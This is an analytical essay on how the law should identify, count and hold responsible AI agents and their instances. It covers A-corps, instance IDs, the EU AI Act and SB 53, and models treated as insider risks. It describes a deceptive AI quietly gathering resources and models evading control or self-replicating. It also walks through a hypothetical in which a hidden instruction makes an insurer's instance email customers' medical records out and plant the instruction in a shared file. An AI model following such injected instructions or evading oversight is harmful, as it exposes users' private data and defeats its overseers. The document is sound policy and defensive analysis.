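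A deceptive AI might behave well while it builds up resources, then use them to do harm. A-corps could make this easier by giving it a legal way to get rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's assets would be visible to the legal system, which could confiscate them. They also argue that other A-corps would have reason to stop the AI, because those A-corps would benefit from a stable legal order. This last argument is less reassuring if the other A-corps run on the same model as the deceptive AI and share its aims.

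Another objection is that A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also restrict what A-corps do, or require more variety in how companies train models. These measures assume that people would keep enough political power to adopt them, and part of the objection is that they might not.

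### Numbering the instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the more modest proposal that each instance carry an identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own tail number. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance, and would link to information such as safety documents and past incidents. For most purposes, the paper treats an instance as one chat session with one user. Regenerating a reply creates a new instance, while reopening a saved conversation would keep the old identifier.

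An instance's ID would also link to the instances it started and the one that started it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several helpers, perhaps through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

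This system doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how many agents there are. The same incident can appear in the record of one instance, one user, one version of a model or every version, so an investigator can choose the grouping that suits the question. In the router crime, investigators might have used IDs to find out who had started the unknown Claude, and the records could have outlasted the Qwen agents. Neither the IDs nor the records would have shown whether the instances shared goals, but a court doesn't need to know this to hold the person behind them responsible.

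People could still avoid the links by manually copying text into a new conversation, or avoid IDs entirely by running a model on their own computers. A criminal who used somebody else's ID could get an innocent person accused. A long-lived ID could also reveal a lot about its user's habits. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, particularly where AIs move large sums of money or contact people. A service might let in an agent without an ID but slow it down.

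### Holding only people responsible

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that when robots and AI cause injuries, the law's main question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings." On this view, thin identity is enough. Investigators still need to know which person or firm the AI agents belonged to, but the number of agents matters much less, because that person or firm is still there after the instances have ended, usually has something to lose, and may be able to compensate the victim.

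Arbel and colleagues object that people often can't prevent what their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, since managers can't read everyone's mind or watch everyone all day. Checking every decision an AI agent made would remove most of the benefit of having one. The agent's owner may also be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find.

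A Wal-Mart employee will still exist at the trial and has strong reasons to avoid prison, which weakens the comparison with Wal-Mart. A company that can't supervise every decision its AI instances make can still choose how many to run, what access to give them, and whether to use them at all. Making it pay for harm without proof that it was careless would give it a reason to make those choices well.

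Direct penalties would make the most sense for an AI that ran for years, controlled its own money and had no owner close enough to restrain it. For an assistant that spends twenty minutes working on a router, IDs combined with liability for people and firms seem to offer most of the benefit with far fewer untested assumptions.

### One leak and five remedies

Finding the responsible person does not stop the harm. Suppose an insurer uses forty instances of a model to process claims. One instance opens a document in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction, and emails several customers' medical records to an outside address. It also saves the instruction in a file that all forty consult.

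| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the instance | That instance's work | The other 39, with the note still in their shared file |
| Withdraw its credentials | Its access to the insurer's email | The instance itself, with any other access it has, and the other 39 |
| Delete the note and block email to unknown addresses | This kind of leak by email at this insurer | Other firms' instances, which may fall for the same trick |
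| Withdraw or retrain the model | Every instance of the old version that the developer controls | Any copies outside the developer's control |
| Hold the insurer liable | Nothing directly | All forty, until the insurer acts |

Stopping the instance is quick, but it may destroy evidence if nobody saves its context first. Someone might choose this remedy because they think this instance is the whole AI, or because they make the opposite mistake and think the other 39 have nothing to do with the harm. We can't tell which from the choice of remedy alone.

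The effect of withdrawing credentials depends on how the insurer issued them. If all forty instances use the same login, cancelling it stops the leak at once but also stops all legitimate email, and the log may not show which instance sent the records. With separate logins, the insurer can block one instance but may miss the next one to read the note. Chan and colleagues also point out that one service can cancel an agent's access without preventing it from using others. An ID shared across services would let them report the same agent to the company running it.

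The software change is probably the best immediate repair, because it reaches all forty instances and the note they share. It doesn't fix the model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents, which could affect every other customer. Retraining might reduce that weakness, but it takes longer and doesn't delete the insurer's note, which a retrained model might still follow. Withdrawing the model in the meantime would protect other customers but would interrupt a great deal of harmless work.

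Of the five repairs, only liability could compensate the people whose records leaked. It also gives the insurer a reason to make the other repairs within its control. If the instances formed an A-corp, a fine might lead the manager to limit what its helpers could email. But the insurer could impose the same limit itself, without first giving the AIs money to lose.

### The units in laws and official guidance

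Laws already use several different units. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires companies to ensure people know when they are dealing with an "AI system", and the Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". For a customer who needs to know they aren't talking to a human, the notice is equally useful whether the company runs one instance or a thousand. But as Chan and colleagues note, someone can know they are dealing with an AI without knowing which one. The notice alone wouldn't help them report a particular instance.

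California's SB 53, passed in 2025, treats the model as the unit of regulation. It requires certain developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a "frontier model" escapes its developer's or user's control. This unit makes sense for dangers that come from training but is less suitable for describing what happened in an incident. The law treats some cases of a model deceiving its developer as a "critical safety incident", but Arbel and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to attribute a model's evasion of control when the system spans millions of instances. If several hundred instances took part in one deception, a regulator might receive one report or several hundred, and the totals would mean different things.

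The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report explicitly about groups of agents, for its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report does not commit the government to any policy. Reid and colleagues define an agent as a language model together with the software that lets it plan, act and observe the results in a loop. This definition alone doesn't settle whether two runs of the same model and software are one agent or two.

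Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents mainly by who can control them. In some, a single organisation governs every agent and can change or stop the whole system. In others, several organisations share a platform and agree on rules, so none of them can control everything alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. The insurer with forty instances belongs to the first kind. If its agents also negotiated with a repair company's agents, it could stop its own agents but would need the repair company's help to stop the others.

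This classification avoids much of the difficulty of counting agents, since officials can ask who is able to stop them without deciding how many there are. Reid and colleagues also warn that populations of agents could replicate themselves, take over shared infrastructure or gain abilities that no single member has, so they clearly don't assume that AI acts as one agent in one place. But they set out to study interactions between agents, so their report can't show how officials think when nobody has raised that subject. They also caution that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply that agents think as humans do.

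### The model as a powerful insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), compares AI models to powerful people inside an organisation. Companies have long known how to manage such people by establishing who each person is, limiting what that person can access, and recording what they do. Nadella thinks companies should apply the same principles to AI, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control.

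Other publications also compare AI to people inside an organisation. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) describes AI agents "joining" at work and recommends treating AI as a "teammate". *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust and argues that some methods for managing human insiders also work for AI.

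The comparison gets several important things right, and they hold however many copies are running. An insider can cause harm without malice, so a company can take precautions without first deciding whether an AI has intentions. Insiders also do harm through access they legitimately have. The insurer's instance already had the medical records and an email account, so it didn't need to break in. Nadella adds that the controls on a model must sit outside it, where the model can't change them, and that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised.

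One of Nadella's principles, that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work, suits copies better than people. One employee can check another's work, but a second instance of the same model doesn't count as a second employee. Instances with the same weights should count as one model for this purpose, so Nadella recommends using different models.

Comparing AI models to employees is less helpful for deciding how to assign identities. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella said in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. If a company issues one identity per model, a thousand instances will share it, and the records may not show which of them opened a file. If it issues one per instance, it will have a thousand identities whose holders share much the same weaknesses,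 unlike the employees in an ordinary workforce. The company probably needs both kinds of identity, so that it can trace an action to one instance and then find every other instance that might do the same.

Nadella also proposes an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always "pause or shut down a model mid-task". But a widely used model may be in the middle of thousands of tasks at once, whereas an employee is usually doing one. Stopping only one run would leave the rest of the insurer's instances reading the note, and stopping them all would interrupt every customer's claim. Companies may need both kinds of brake, and staff who know which one they are using.

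In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) take the comparison furthest, arguing that the risk from AI models in sensitive government work is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. Most existing US rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI at all. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models before giving them access, monitoring them continuously and revoking access when necessary.

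The warning about a gap in the rules is useful, but "indistinguishable" seems too strong. Pistillo and colleagues list self-replication among the things a misbehaving model might do. They don't discuss the many authorised copies that an agency may already be running, even though they mention a US military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. A human spy can read far fewer files in a day than many copies working at once. Testing one instance can also reveal a weakness that all of them share, whereas vetting one employee tells an agency little about the others. The test is less informative about instances that have since read different documents.

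These writers often write "a model" or "an insider", but this is weak evidence that they picture a single agent, since "a model" may mean any model. Procedures would be better evidence than wording. If a company's emergency plan lets staff stop a single run but gives them no way to find the others with the same instructions, the people who wrote it may well have overlooked the copies, although they may also have run out of time or money.
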